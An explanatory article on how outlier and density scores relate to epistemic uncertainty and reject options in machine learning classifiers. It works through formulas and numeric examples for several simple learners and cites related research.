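# Outlier scores and rejection rules as measures of uncertainty from sparse training data

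## What sparse training data does to a prediction

A supervised learning model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them, and then predicts labels for new inputs. The examples rarely cover all inputs evenly. Where they are few, the model may be wrong even though its output looks as confident as it does elsewhere. A common remedy is to compute an *outlier score*, a number that rises as an input becomes less like the training inputs (the distance to the nearest of them, for instance), and to withhold the prediction when the score passes a threshold. This uses an input's unusualness to measure how uncertain the prediction is, but the two are different and correlate only under certain assumptions.

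### Two queries in a plane

Suppose a classifier is trained on red and black points that form two overlapping clouds in a plane, and it has to colour two new points. One falls in the overlap and has about as many red neighbours as black ones. The other falls far from both clouds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this picture to separate two reasons for being unsure. The first point is uncertain because the colours are mixed there, so even someone who knew the exact share of red and black at every spot could do no better than toss a coin. The second is uncertain because the classifier has no examples nearby, though someone who knew the exact shares might know that every point there is black.

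*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true relation between inputs and labels. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing that relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both, but can resolve only the second uncertainty, by checking a dictionary.

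Two older terms describe the same two points by how the data support the classes. The point in the overlap is a case of *conflict*, meaning that the data support more than one class, and the point in the gap is a case of *ignorance*, meaning that they support none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the terms to a 2008 paper by Hüllermeier and Brinker, *Learning Valued Preference Structures for Solving Classification Problems*, which splits a problem with many classes into one small problem for each pair of classes. An outlier score measures ignorance in this sense, because it detects missing evidence but not conflict in the existing evidence.

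An ordinary classifier outputs only one probability per class, so it gives neither quantity. An output of 0.5 for red would be reasonable at both points. Averaging over possibilities does not help, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with a coin. Suppose one person knows that the coin is fair, and another knows nothing about it and considers every bias equally likely. Both assign heads a probability of 1/2.

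In gaps in the training data, a classifier often makes a confident prediction, which is more misleading than an output of 0.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a one-dimensional example in which a standard classifier's uncertainty peaks in the middle, where the classes overlap and the training data are densest, and falls as inputs move outwards. A threshold on the classifier's confidence would therefore reject inputs in the well-sampled middle and accept inputs far from any training data.

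Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once the builder adds another, in which case the apparent chance was due to a missing feature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more examples, so adding the feature raises epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty.

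Epistemic uncertainty may arise because the builder chose the wrong family of models (straight lines for a curved relation), or because there is too little data to pick out the right member of the right family. Outlier scores are meant to measure *data-sparsity uncertainty*, the part that comes from having few training examples relevant to the input. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* that methods for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty often neglect model bias. Scores based on sparsity also leave it out.

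*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the literature for repeatedly confusing a model's predictions with the process that generates the data. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty contradict each other, so it helps to check what each author means by the terms.

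### From an empty region to a likely error

Why should an empty region mean a bad prediction? The argument has four steps:

1. The density of training inputs around the query is low.
2. So few labelled examples lie near it.
3. So many functions fit the training data and still give different answers at the query.
4. So the model's expected error there is well above the error that nobody could avoid.

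Researchers often rely on this chain of inferences. According to *probly* (2026), the paper behind a software library for uncertainty estimation, *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* has become a standard task for evaluating uncertainty estimates and is most often used as a stand-in for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The task checks whether the estimate is higher on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. The intuition is that such inputs are the clearest case of ignorance. But each inference in the list needs an assumption.

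Density describes a region's share of the training distribution, but a model learns from the number of examples there. A region that holds a thousandth of the distribution contains about one example if the training set has a thousand, and about ten thousand if it has ten million. A fixed threshold on density treats the two cases alike. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, while the ratio of densities that best detects out-of-distribution inputs does not change.

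This step also needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs tend to share labels. Distance between raw pixels is a poor choice. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a white cat that is closer in pixels to a dog than to the other cats.

The step from few neighbours to many candidate functions matters most to the argument, and it assumes that the model learns locally. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe such learning in very flexible methods, among which they count nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep neural networks. These methods make no explicit assumption about the overall shape of the relation. They treat a class as roughly the region where they have seen its examples, so distant labels do little to constrain the prediction at the query. If the model family can produce almost any boundary, the boundaries that fit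 all the data will disagree about whether a query in the gap is on the red or the black side.

The trained classifier is only one of these functions. It can be confident in the gap because training selected a single boundary, even though others were also consistent with the data.

Uncertainty away from the training data also depends on how flexible the model is. In *Reliable Classification*, Senge, Bösner and colleagues draw a query point some distance from the training points of two classes. Every straight line that separates the classes puts the query on the negative side, so assuming a straight boundary leaves no ignorance about its class. If curved boundaries are allowed, some that fit the data equally well put the query on the positive side.

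Hüllermeier and Waegeman repeat the exercise with rectangles, where points inside are positive and points outside are negative. The data determine the labels of two of three queries if the sides must be parallel to the axes, but of none if the rectangles may tilt. In both examples, the training points and queries stay the same when the family changes, so a density score would too, while epistemic uncertainty rises from zero for the queries whose labels are no longer determined.

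*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), treats out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty depends on a set of plausible models, while whether an input is OOD does not depend on any model. Mucsányi and colleagues still expect epistemic uncertainty to be higher on OOD inputs, and think OOD tests are justified to some extent. Agreement within a rigid model family can also mislead. For example, if every model is a straight line but the true boundary is curved, their agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Senge and colleagues say that their method takes its modelling assumptions for granted.

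When different functions give different answers, a serious error is possible, but how serious depends on how the model has to use the answer.

### Regret

The *regret* at an input is the model's expected loss there minus the loss of the best possible predictor. Write $p^*(y \mid x)$ for the true distribution of labels at input $x$, $H(x)$ for the model's prediction, $h^*(x)$ for the best prediction available to someone who knows $p^*$, and $\ell$ for the loss. In the formulation of Paplhám and colleagues, the realised regret is

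$$E^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(H(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(h^*(x), y)\big].$$

The term to the left of the minus sign is the model's risk at $x$, and the term to the right is the unavoidable, aleatoric part.

A learner cannot compute the regret, because $p^*$ is unknown. It can only average the regret over the relations that are still plausible, weighting each by its probability given the training data. This average is the *expected regret*. For a Bayesian learner, it equals familiar measures of epistemic uncertainty. Under squared loss, for example, it is the variance of the predicted mean across plausible relations.

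Suppose a wrong colour has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. In the overlap, suppose every plausible relation gives red a probability of 0.5. The expected loss is 0.5, and the regret is zero because the best predictor would do no better. In the gap, suppose two relations are equally plausible, one giving red a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The model must predict a colour, and it predicts red. Its expected loss is also 0.5, but someone who knew which relation was true would have an expected loss of only 0.1, so the expected regret is 0.4. A rule based on total expected loss would treat the two queries the same.

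The realised regret in the gap is either 0 or 0.8, never the expected 0.4. If the relation that favours red is true, the model has guessed correctly and its realised regret is zero. If the other relation is true, the model loses 0.9 when it could have lost 0.1, so its realised regret is 0.8. An outlier score doesn't depend on which relation is true, so at best it can track the expected regret. The expected regret in turn depends on the list of plausible relations. If the true relation is missing from that list, the expected regret can be close to zero at an input where the realised regret is large.

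Sparse data matter for a decision only to the extent that they leave the best choice uncertain, so the last step of the chain can fail. Suppose one of the two relations gives red a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.65. A classifier that only names a colour chooses red under both, so its regret is zero. The disagreement still matters to a forecaster who has to report the probability.

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem with a known true curve, noise level and density of training inputs. One stretch of the input range has a fast-oscillating curve and little noise, another has very few training inputs, and a third has heavy noise. They fitted one model to a sample and compared which fifth of the inputs each criterion would reject. Minimising the total risk rejects the noisy stretch. OOD detection rejects the thinly sampled one. Minimising regret rejects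 the inputs where the fitted curve is wrong, which form a largely different set from the other two. As the oscillating stretch illustrates, a sampling density that would be ample for a slowly varying curve can be too low to capture a fast-oscillating one.

### Outliers, OOD inputs and novelties

Terms for unusual inputs, like terms for uncertainty, are used loosely. Ruff and colleagues start from the set $\{x : p(x) \le \tau\}$, the inputs at which the density $p$ of normal data is at most a threshold $\tau$. An *outlier*, in the narrow sense, is a rare but genuine draw from that distribution. An *anomaly* comes from a different distribution, and a *novelty* comes from a new region of a distribution that changes over time. If the normal data are cats, a LaPerm (a rare breed) is an outlier, a dog is an anomaly, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues then set the distinction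 aside because, they argue, the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. This is a problem for anyone building a rejection rule, because a high score does not show which of the three an input is.

An *OOD input* is one that comes from a distribution other than the one behind the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the ways this can happen. Under covariate shift the inputs change and the set of labels stays, as when a model trained on photographs receives sketches. Under semantic shift the inputs belong to classes that the model has never had. (Yang and colleagues reserve "novelty" for inputs that fit no training category, so their usage differs from that of Ruff and colleagues.)

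Regret works well for covariate shift, where a correct label is available and the model may or may not predict it, but badly for semantic shift. If the only available labels are dog breeds and the picture shows a cat, every label is wrong. The best predictor restricted to those labels is then as wrong as the model, so the regret is zero, even though there are good reasons not to label the picture with a breed.

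Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may still come from the training distribution, so low density does not prove that anything has shifted. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input may also fall where training data are dense, in which case it would not be an outlier.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Cats and dogs overlapped heavily in the network's *feature space*, the vectors that an inner layer computes from the images. Telling cats from vehicles did not require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs. They used the *Mahalanobis distance* as the outlier score, which measures how far a vector lies from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. Its AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random out-of-distribution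 input above a random in-distribution one, was 0.537, where chance gives 0.5.

### The reject option

A model with a *reject option* can withhold a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model as a predictor joined to a rejector, which either passes on the prediction or returns a special symbol instead. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the model predicts. Error rates for these models should be reported with coverage, because a model that rejects nearly every input can have a very low error rate. Paplhám and colleagues average both risk and regret over only the accepted inputs.

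A rejection rule can withhold a prediction because several labels are plausible at the input (*ambiguity rejection*) or because the input is unlike the training data (*novelty rejection*). These match the two queries, and rejection based on an outlier score is novelty rejection.

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, illustrates novelty and ambiguity with tumours plotted by two measurements of their cell nuclei. One new tumour lies far from all earlier cases, and another lies where benign and malignant cases mix. The distant tumour would stand out even without the diagnoses, but the ambiguous one would not, because the mixture is visible only when the cases are labelled. Novelty rejection therefore needs no labels and can run before the predictor, which makes it easy to add to an existing system. Because it ignores labels, however, it does not reflect how hard they are to predict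 in a given region.

The kinds of rejection don't fully match the kinds of uncertainty in one case. Hendrickx and colleagues also classify errors as ambiguity when the true relation lies outside the model family, such as when a straight boundary is fitted to a curved one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify these errors as epistemic. They can occur where training data is dense, and outlier scores won't flag them there.

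The term "reject option" covers systems that measure different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that most papers on the subject use class probabilities and so capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty, while some reject outliers and mean epistemic uncertainty. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, classify reject options by the quantity that the threshold applies to. The classical, aleatoric kind applies it to the unavoidable loss, the Bayesian kind to the total expected loss, and the epistemic kind to the expected regret.

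The running example in Franc and Paplham's paper shows how much the aleatoric and epistemic rules can differ. Inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. The label is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$, which is smallest at −8. Under squared loss, with a loss of 1 for each rejection, the aleatoric rule predicts only where that variance is at most 1, which is for inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3. Fewer than one training input in a thousand falls there. This is the correct choice if the relation between input and label is fully known, as the aleatoric rule assumes, but a learner with ten examples would be predicting almost exclusively where it has no data. When the epistemic rule is fitted to ten examples, its expected regret is lowest near the bulk of the training inputs and grows in both directions.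 It therefore predicts in an interval around those inputs and rejects the distant, low-noise region that the aleatoric rule accepts.

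## When an outlier score equals the uncertainty

In Franc and Paplham's straight-line example, a threshold on distance from the training inputs would have rejected mostly the same inputs as the epistemic rule. For four simple learning methods, the formula for the uncertainty is short enough to show where the outlier score appears and what else the formula contains.

The formulas below are mostly for squared loss, under which the expected regret is the variance of the predicted mean. A score that only ranks inputs in the same order as this variance is still useful, because at any given coverage, rejecting by the score and rejecting by the variance exclude the same inputs. The size of the variance matters when a builder wants to set a threshold in units of loss or compare models trained on different amounts of data.

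### Counting labels in a cell

Divide the plane of red and black points into square cells of equal size, and predict the share of red in each cell from the labels in that cell alone. Suppose that before any labels arrive, every share $q$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). If $k$ of the $n$ labels in a cell are red, the plausibility of $q$ becomes proportional to $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$. This is a beta distribution, with mean $m = (k+1)/(n+2)$ and variance

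$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}.$$

When the labels split evenly, $m = 1/2$ and the variance is $0.25/(n+3)$.

| Labels in the cell, evenly split | Variance | Standard deviation | Expected regret when naming a colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.084 |
| 200 | 0.0012 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The right-hand column gives the regret for a classifier that loses 1 for a wrong colour and 0 for a right one. Franc and Paplham's formula for this loss is the average of the larger class probability over the plausible shares, minus the larger class probability of the averaged prediction. Going from 2 labels to 200 divides the variance by about 40 but the regret by only about 7, because the regret is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of labels.

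The cells are equal in size, so the share of the training data in a cell is a crude estimate of its density, and the negative logarithm of that share is an outlier score. Among evenly mixed cells, ranking by this score gives the same order as ranking by uncertainty.

A density score no longer matches the uncertainty when cells have different mixes of labels. A cell with 20 red labels and no black ones has a variance of 0.0019, and an evenly mixed cell needs about 130 labels to match that. A density score therefore ranks the all-red cell as more uncertain than an evenly mixed cell with 100 labels, although the all-red cell has the lower variance.

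A surprising label can also raise the uncertainty. After ten red labels the variance is 0.0059, and if the eleventh label is black it rises to 0.0093. If the rest of the data is fixed, the cell's outlier score can only fall as its count grows, whereas the variance falls only on average.

In an empty cell, the variance of 0.083 comes entirely from the prior. A builder who expected most shares to be near one half would give the same cell a smaller variance, and the cell would have no data to contradict it. The variance depends more on the prior in regions with less data.

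Hüllermeier and Waegeman object to variance as a measure of ignorance because the uniform distribution, arguably the least informed state, does not maximise it. If the share of red must be either 0 or 1, with equal plausibility, the variance is 0.25, three times that of the uniform distribution. But 0.25 is the right value for a measure of regret, because a forecast of 0.5 would lose 0.25 more than the forecast of someone who knew the share, whether the share was 0 or 1.

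### Fitting a straight line

The labels in one cell don't affect the predictions in any other. Fitting a straight line is the opposite extreme, because every label affects the prediction everywhere.

Suppose the labels follow a line plus noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every input. The least-squares prediction at $x$ is $\bar{y} + b(x - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means of the training inputs and labels and $b$ is the fitted slope. The mean label has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The slope has variance $\sigma^2/(n s^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the training inputs, computed with divisor $n$. The two errors are uncorrelated, and the distance from the mean multiplies the error in the slope, so the variance of the fitted mean is

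$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (x-\bar{x})^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+d^2)}{n}, \qquad d = \frac{|x-\bar{x}|}{s}.$$

Here $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the query from the training inputs. With several input variables, the formula stays the same and $d^2 = (x-\bar{x})^\top S^{-1}(x-\bar{x})$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, again with divisor $n$. For a Bayesian learner who knows the noise variance and starts with a flat prior over lines, the formula gives the posterior variance, which is also the expected regret under squared loss. Since $\sigma^2$ and $n$ are the same for every query, the Mahalanobis distance ranks queries exactly by their uncertainty.

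Ten training inputs at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 10$ have mean 5.5 and $s^2 = 8.25$. A query at 20 has $d^2 = 14.5^2/8.25 = 25.5$, so $d$ is about 5 and the variance of the fitted mean is $26.5/10 = 2.65$ times the noise variance. This factor is 0.35 at the edge of the data, $x = 10$, and 0.1 at the centre.

Now measure each of the ten inputs again, with fresh labels. The mean and spread of the inputs do not change, so the query at 20 is still 5 standard deviations out. But $n$ is now 20, and the factor falls to 1.32. With about 265 labels, all of them at inputs between 1 and 10, the prediction at 20 would be as well determined as the prediction at the centre was with ten. It would still be just as much of an outlier. (The labels have to be fresh. If someone copies the ten records by accident, the formula also reports half the variance, although nobody has learned anything.)

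All this depends on the relation being a straight line. Adding a squared term to the model, with the same data, raises the factor at 20 from 2.65 to about 80, even though the query's distance in $x$ hasn't changed. The formula still holds, but only if $d$ measures distance in the pair $(x, x^2)$, where the query is about 28 standard deviations from the mean. A Mahalanobis distance equals the uncertainty of a linear model only when it is computed in the variables that the model is linear in.

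The fitted mean can also have a large variance at a query that looks typical. Averaged over the training inputs, $d^2$ equals the number of input variables. With 50 variables and 100 examples, the average factor is $(1+50)/100 = 0.51$, so even at a typical training input the variance of the fitted mean is about half the noise variance. An outlier score that compares each query with the training inputs would not flag any of these typical inputs.

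When the noise is unequal, unweighted distance from the mean no longer ranks predictions exactly by their uncertainty. In the running example of Franc and Paplham, the noise variance depends on the input, so each training example counts in inverse proportion to the noise variance at its position. Suppose there are two training inputs, at −2 and 2, where the noise variance in their example is 1.54 and 4.1. With a flat prior, the fitted line runs through both labels, so the variance of the prediction at each input equals the noise variance there, although the two inputs are equally far from the mean. The most certain prediction is at about −0.9, closer to the less noisy label. A distance that weights each example by its precision would rank the predictions correctly.

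### Averaging nearby labels

Most modern classifiers are less rigid than a line. A simple flexible method predicts at $x$ by averaging the labels of the training inputs inside a window around $x$. If $m$ labels fall in the window, and each has noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(x)/m$. The expected number of neighbours is $N h^D p(x)$, where $N$ is the size of the training set, $h$ the width of the window, $D$ the number of input variables and $p(x)$ the density of training inputs. So

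$$\text{variance at } x \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{N h^D p(x)}.$$

A smooth kernel, which weights near neighbours more than distant ones, only adds a constant that depends on its shape.

This is the closest thing to a general justification for density scores. If the noise is the same everywhere, the variance is inversely proportional to the density, so the negative log density ranks inputs exactly by uncertainty. If the noise varies between places, the ranking by uncertainty depends on the ratio $\sigma^2(x)/p(x)$.

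Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with one input variable, and the window has width 0.1. At one point the density is 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, so the window holds about 100 neighbours and the prediction has variance $0.25/100 = 0.0025$. At another point the density is 0.02 and the noise has standard deviation 0.05, so the window holds about 2 neighbours and the variance is $0.0025/2 = 0.00125$. The prediction is more certain at the sparse point, even though that point would be the first rejected under any density score.

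An expected count of 2 is a weak basis for an approximation. In about 14% of training sets, the sparse window would be empty and the method would have no labels to average. The conclusion still holds whenever the window contains at least one neighbour, because a single label there has variance 0.0025, the same as the average of a hundred noisy labels.

Local learning quickly runs out of data as the number of dimensions grows. In five dimensions, a window with sides of 0.1 has a volume of 0.00001, so with 1,000 examples at density 1, the expected number of neighbours in it is 0.01. A wider window contains more neighbours, but the average then mixes labels from places where the true relation may differ.

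### NUQ: a rejection score from neighbours

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, turn this variance into a score for rejecting inputs, which they call NUQ. For two classes, write $\eta(x)$ for the true probability of one class and $\hat\eta(x)$ for the kernel-weighted share of that class among the neighbours. A label that is either 0 or 1 has noise variance $\eta(1-\eta)$, so the variance of the estimate is

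$$\tau^2(x) \approx \frac{C\,\eta(x)\,(1-\eta(x))}{N h^D p(x)},$$

where $C$ depends only on the kernel. The classifier's excess risk (its regret under 0/1 loss) is at most $2|\hat\eta - \eta|$. For large samples the estimation error is roughly normal, and the average size of a normal error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. This gives an epistemic score of $2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\tau(x)$, or about $1.6\,\tau(x)$. Adding the unavoidable risk $\min\{\eta, 1-\eta\}$ gives a total score.

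The method needs no retraining. It works on the feature vectors that an already trained network computes:

1. Store the feature vectors of the training examples with their labels.
2. Find the query's nearest neighbours among them and weight each by the kernel.
3. Estimate the class probabilities from the weighted labels.
4. Estimate the density, either with the same kernel or with one Gaussian distribution per class.
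5. Plug both estimates into the formula for $\tau$.

Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the window width with the best cross-validated accuracy, assuming that a width that suits classification also suits detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 20 neighbours were enough to get close to the best results.

For rejection they set the loss of an error to 1 and the cost of rejecting to $\lambda$. Their rule presumes that the unavoidable risk is too high until the data show otherwise. It accepts an input only if

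$$\min\{\hat\eta, 1-\hat\eta\} + z\,\hat\tau \le \lambda,$$

where $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for a confidence level of 95%.

Suppose rejection costs 0.1, and the window around a query holds 19 red labels and 1 black one, all with equal weight. The estimated risk is 0.05 and $\hat\tau$ is 0.049, so the left side is 0.13 and the rule rejects. With ten times as much data from the same source, the window would hold about 190 red labels and 10 black ones. The estimated risk would be the same, but $\hat\tau$ would fall to 0.015, so the left side would be 0.075 and the rule would accept. The density would also be the same, so no fixed threshold on density could make both decisions.

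Kotelevskii and colleagues prove that this rule's loss at an input approaches the best possible loss as the training set grows, provided the window shrinks slowly enough for the number of neighbours to keep growing. The proof requires a positive density at the input, so it does not cover inputs that the training source never produces.

The formula can also fail in small samples. The algorithm estimates the noise as $\hat\eta(1-\hat\eta)$, which is zero when all the neighbours have the same label. A query whose few neighbours are all red therefore gets an epistemic score of zero, however far away they are. The cell model avoids this problem because its variance is still 0.0375 after two red labels and no black ones. A simple fix would be to replace the raw estimate with $m(1-m)$ from that model.

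In a simulation with one input variable, Kotelevskii and colleagues compared NUQ with a simpler rule that thresholds the estimated risk and does not use $\hat\tau$. NUQ did better at a sparsely sampled point, but the simpler rule did better at a point where the labels had no noise, because it quickly learned the right class while NUQ kept rejecting.

The published benchmark results give only limited evidence about the noise term. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, NUQ took its density from one Gaussian per class, as does DDU, a method that scores inputs by feature density alone. Their AUROCs against three sets of OOD images were 0.897 and 0.896, 0.923 and 0.921, and 0.968 and 0.971. Multiplying by the label noise made no visible difference, which is unsurprising because the benchmark only measures how well the scores separate images from different datasets, and label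 noise has little to do with which dataset an image came from. NUQ beat DDU by a wide margin on ImageNet, but there it used the kernel density, and Kotelevskii and colleagues think that the Gaussian model fitted the features badly.

Kotelevskii and colleagues ran a test closer to regret, using handwritten digits rotated by 30 to 45 degrees, which keep their labels but look unfamiliar. They ranked the digits by uncertainty using different methods. The network was clearly more accurate on the digits that NUQ ranked as most certain than on those that DDU did, and NUQ's ranking did about as well as one from an ensemble of several networks.

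### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common kernel is $\exp(-r^2/2L^2)$, where $r$ is the distance between the inputs and $L$ is the *length scale*. If the labels are function values plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance of the function at $x$ is

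$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big(K + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} k(X,x),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between them and $I$ is the identity matrix. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give this formula with the noise variance added, which makes it the total uncertainty.

The labels affect the predicted mean but not the variance $v(x)$. Once the kernel and the noise are fixed, $v(x)$ depends only on where the query lies in relation to the training inputs, so a builder could compute it for any query before collecting a single label. It is both an outlier score and a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses it in both roles, treating the uncertainty as a stand-in for whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

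The length scale decides what counts as far. With one training example at distance $r$, the formula reduces to

$$v = 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2/L^2}}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the query is 2 units from the training example. If the length scale $L$ is 1, the posterior variance is 0.98, so the example barely reduces the uncertainty about the query. If $L = 5$, the posterior variance is 0.16, even though the inputs are the same. The share of variance removed is 0.02 with the short length scale and 0.84 with the long one. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) proposes a score between 0 and 1 based on this reduction, and uses it to decide when an input is too unfamiliar for the model to make a reliable prediction.

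*Informative Planning in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) informally describes the length scale as the "radius of a neighborhood", with a separate radius for each input variable. A variable with a very long radius hardly affects the distance. This can be useful, for example when the label barely depends on that variable, but a plain distance doesn't account for how much the label depends on each variable.

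Gaussian processes and straight lines give different variances for distant inputs. With this kernel, $v(x)$ cannot exceed the variance that the function had before any data arrived. At $L = 1$, a query 3 units from the example and one 300 units away both score 1.00 to two decimals, whereas under the straight line the variance keeps growing with the square of the distance. Extra labels also affect the two models differently. Doubling the number of labels halved the line's variance everywhere, but with this kernel, a thousand new labels at the same training input leave the variance 2 units away at 0.98, because the kernel allows the function to change almost completely over that distance.

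The uncertainty is independent of the labels only while the kernel and the noise are fixed. *Informative Planning in the Presence of Outliers* notes that it is common to choose the length scale and similar settings by maximising the likelihood of the labels. Two datasets with identical inputs but different labels can then have different length scales, and so different uncertainty at the same query. In classification, the uncertainty depends on the labels even when these settings are fixed. The noise is no longer normal, so the formula above does not apply, and the usual approximations to the posterior variance depend on the predicted probabilities.

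### Sample size, noise and smoothness

In all four cases, the uncertainty depends on where the query lies relative to the training inputs, but each formula also uses information that an outlier score alone does not contain.

Sample size is the simplest factor that an outlier score can leave out. A Mahalanobis distance, like a density, settles at a fixed value as the training set grows, while the uncertainty of a well-specified model keeps shrinking. A team that retrains on ten times as much data from the same source and keeps its old density threshold will reject about the same share of inputs, even if the variance at each input has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value. An expected count of neighbours, or $(1+d^2)/n$, accounts for sample size with no extra computation.

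Li and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final linear layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, keeping a distribution over the layer's parameters instead of a single best setting. As they added training data, the distribution contracted and the resulting uncertainty became worse at detecting OOD images, until it did little better than an ordinary layer with one setting. As with the straight line, a linear layer is a rigid model, so more labels for the familiar classes narrow the range of plausible predictions everywhere, including far from those classes. That certainty is justified only to the extent that the assumption of a linear form holds.

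Ordinary regression data provide similar evidence. *CREDO* (2026), which introduces a method for prediction intervals, sorts the test points of 12 regression datasets into outliers and inliers by density. Epistemic uncertainty made up a larger share of total uncertainty for outliers, most clearly in the smaller datasets. The difference was negligible in some datasets, which the paper attributes to models whose form gives nearly uniform epistemic uncertainty whatever the local density. The result supports using density as a rough guide to epistemic uncertainty when data are scarce. But the method itself estimated that uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that predictions were worse for outliers.

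Local noise is harder to put back, because estimating it requires labels from the region where they are scarce. If the noise is normal and a window holds two labels, a 95% confidence interval for the noise's standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The correction that made the sparse point in the kernel example more certain would be worthless if it were based on those two labels alone. It has to come from knowledge of the measuring process, or from a model that shares information about noise across inputs. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses such a model, with one Gaussian process for the mean of the label and another for its spread. As the dataset grows, the uncertainty about both functions shrinks, but the estimated spread of the labels remains.

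The uncertainty depends on how fast the true function can vary, especially far from the data, and the inputs carry no information about that rate. Different assumptions about it explain the difference between factors of 2.65 and 80 when the line gained a squared term, and between variances of 0.98 and 0.16 when the length scale changed. A builder has to assume the rate or learn it from labels, which is possible only where labels exist. The kernel formula omits the rate, since it covers the noise in the average but not the bias that arises when the function changes within the window. Kotelevskii and colleagues' proof for NUQ deals with that bias by assuming a limit on the curvature of the class probabilities, but their score has no term for the bias.

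## Choosing and computing an outlier score

The formulas for the cell, the straight line, the window and the Gaussian process all start from a given set of input variables. A builder first has to choose those variables well, because no density estimate can make up for a bad set, and then choose how to compute a score from them.

### Which variables count towards distance

A laser scanner on an aeroplane or a car records a city as a cloud of millions of points, and a classifier then labels each point as, for example, road, building or tree. *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair, 2026) uses a small classifier that takes 17 numbers for each point. Three are coordinates, and the other 14 describe the shape of the surface within 25 centimetres, such as how flat it is and which way it faces. The outlier score comes from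 a density model that uses only the 14 shape descriptors. The test areas lie outside the training areas, so including absolute coordinates in that model could make an ordinary stretch of flat road look highly unusual just because it is in another district.

If we leave a variable out of the distance, we assume that the relation between the other variables and the labels does not depend on that variable. Leaving out coordinates is reasonable if roofs have similar shapes in different cities. If the same shape indicates a hedge in one city and a parked car in another, the assumption fails, and the outlier score would not detect this.

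Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair also discarded the strength of the laser's reflection, which is the main difference between a painted road marking and the asphalt around it. A marking looks like ordinary road by shape alone, so its score is low, but all seven of their classifiers did very badly on markings. This may partly explain why the score worked so unevenly. They called a small patch of neighbouring points uncertain if its score was in the top half. For PointNet++, the strongest classifier, that half contained 94% of the wrongly labelled patches in Paris but only 42% of those in Toronto, where picking half the patches at random would have found 50%.

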